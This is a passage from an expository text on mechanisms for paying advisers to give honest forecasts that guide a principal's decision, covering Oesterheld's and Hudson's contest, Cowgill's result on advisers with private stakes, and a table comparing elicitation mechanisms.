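Suppose studying an option takes effort equivalent to losing 0.02 from an adviser's score, and raises the expected score by 0.1 if the principal takes that option. An adviser who expects the principal to take chocolate with probability 0.6 and strawberry with probability 0.4 has an expected gain, before subtracting effort, of 0.06 from studying chocolate, 0.04 from studying strawberry and nothing from studying mud, so only chocolate and strawberry are worth studying. A principal with unusual tastes may therefore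 get a careless forecast for the option they would like best.

Oesterheld adds that the adviser must think about mud a little, to make sure the rival can't profit by recommending it. Any forecast that doesn't make mud look better than chocolate is enough. If the principal will enjoy chocolate with probability 0.8 and mud with probability 0.01, the rival has to report more than 0.8 for mud to get it chosen. Under the quadratic rule, the adviser loses to that report only if their own forecast for mud is even further from 0.01, and so also above 0.8.

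The payment formula in Hudson's contest doesn't include the principal's utility function, but the advisers still use the function in their calculations. Under payment by result, advisers use it to work out which action they want the principal to take. In the contest, honest rivals with the same beliefs don't care which action the principal takes, and use it only to decide which forecasts deserve the most work.

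### Preferences that no rating can express

An advantage of the contest is that it works for any ranking of outcome distributions, including rankings that fail Chen and colleagues' convexity condition for paying a single adviser. Oesterheld pointed this out after a conversation with Johannes Treutlein, Hudson's co-author on the original proposal.

Ratings of single outcomes can't express every ranking of forecasts, because people can care about features of a forecast that no single outcome shows. For example, an investor may dislike variance, which is visible in the forecast but not in the profit or loss that follows.

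Oesterheld doesn't consider this advantage very important, because he finds maximising expected utility far more plausible than the alternatives. It matters more to anyone who, like Hudson, doubts that people can put numbers on outcomes at all.

The contest doesn't work for every pattern of choice either. Suppose a shopper prefers A to B when only those two are on offer, but switches to B when an obviously inferior version of B is added. The advisers can then change the shopper's choice by misreporting the inferior option, which the shopper won't take. Oesterheld points out that they don't gain from this, but it doesn't hurt them. Hudson's theorem assumes that the principal ranks distributions in a fixed order, whatever else is available, which excludes such shoppers.

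### When the adviser's utility function matters too

Boutilier's compensation rule requires the principal to know what the adviser gains from the decision. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, examines the case where only the adviser knows this gain. For example, a manufacturer asks a division manager how likely high demand is before deciding whether to expand. The manager would benefit personally from the expansion, perhaps through a larger budget, and only the manager knows by how much. Everyone observes demand later, whether or not the firm expands.

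Cowgill proves that if at least two different stakes are possible at every belief, no payment scheme in which the manager reports only a forecast can both guarantee honesty and let the forecast affect the decision. This holds even if the stakes are almost identical, say 0.50 and 0.51. As an honest manager's belief changes, their expected total changes at a rate that depends only on the difference between the payments after high and low demand. This difference is the same for managers with either stake, so the gap between their expected totals must be the same at every belief. But that gap is 0.01 times the probability of expansion, so this probability can't vary with the forecast.

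The firm can do better by asking about the stake as well. In Cowgill's example, expansion earns the firm 1 if demand is high and loses it 1 if demand is low, and the manager's stake is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the forecast. The best arrangement is then a single offer to expand if the manager agrees to pay the firm 1 should demand turn out low. A manager who gives high demand a probability of 0.6 expects to pay 0.4, and so accepts if the expansion is worth more than that to them. The decision now depends on how much the manager wants to expand as well as on the forecast.

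When the action doesn't affect the event, as with the mayor's ceremony and the weather, Della Penna notes that the principal can also pay for a recommendation without following it. The adviser is paid what the recommended action would have been worth in the weather that occurred. The mayor may then have to value a ceremony that never took place, which is harder than valuing one that did.

### The mechanisms side by side

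Della Penna calls the ways around Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result "interchangeable modules". They can serve the same function in a larger design, but they require different things from the principal. The table below covers the main mechanisms and assumes that advisers are risk-neutral.

| Mechanism | Advisers | What it strictly elicits | Utility specified in advance | Rating after the fact | Ranking of forecasts | Main assumption |
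|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring rule | 1 or more | Whole forecast | No | No | Yes | The action doesn't affect the event |
| Asymmetric rule for two outcomes | 1 | Best action and its chance of success | Only which outcome is good | No | Yes | There are only two outcomes |
| Share of the result | 1 | Best action | No | Yes | No | The adviser can predict the rating |
| Shares at rising prices | 1 | Best action and its expected utility | Only a price schedule | Yes | No | The adviser can predict the rating |
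| Payment based on a convex ranking | 1 | Best action, and its whole forecast if the function is strictly convex | The whole ranking, as a formula | No | The formula does it | A suitable convex function exists |
| Oesterheld's procedure | 1 | Best action and its expected utility, or more if the adviser doesn't know the utility function | No | Yes, plus a value for the forecast | Yes | The rating agrees with the choice |
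| Utility plus a small accuracy score | 1 | Best action and its whole forecast | Only the smallest gap between actions | Yes | Yes | The gap is known |
| Accuracy score minus estimated chance error | 1 | Whole forecast for the action taken, but not the best action | No | No | Yes | Each action has several observed outcomes |
| Compensation rule | 1 | Whole forecast | No | No | Yes | The principal knows the adviser's interests, and the action doesn't affect the event |
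| Random choice among all actions | 1 or more | Whole forecast for every action | No | No | Yes | The principal obeys the draw |
| Forecasts of a secret test | 1 or more | Forecast of the test result | No | No | Yes | The principal has an independent test of every action |
| Conditional markets where the best forecast wins | Many | Nothing reliably | No | No | Yes | Traders trust the final forecast to be right |
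| Zero-sum contest | 2 or more | Best action and its whole forecast | No | No | Yes | Advisers share beliefs and reach an equilibrium |
| Zero-sum contest with random choice among acceptable actions | 2 or more | Whole forecast for every acceptable action | No | No | Yes | As for the contest, and the principal obeys the draw |
| Recommender and forecaster | 2 | Best action in the recommender's view and its whole forecast | No | Yes | No | The principal always follows the recommendation |
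| Decision auction | 2 or more | Best action in the winner's view | No | Yes | No | Bidders can bear losses |
| Shares for every adviser | 2 or more | Evidence that changes the decision | No | Yes | Yes, unless the advisers vote | Common prior, and advisers play the honest equilibrium |
| Advisers with opposing interests | 2 or more | A nearly best action | No | No | Yes | A weighted average of their interests is close to the principal's |
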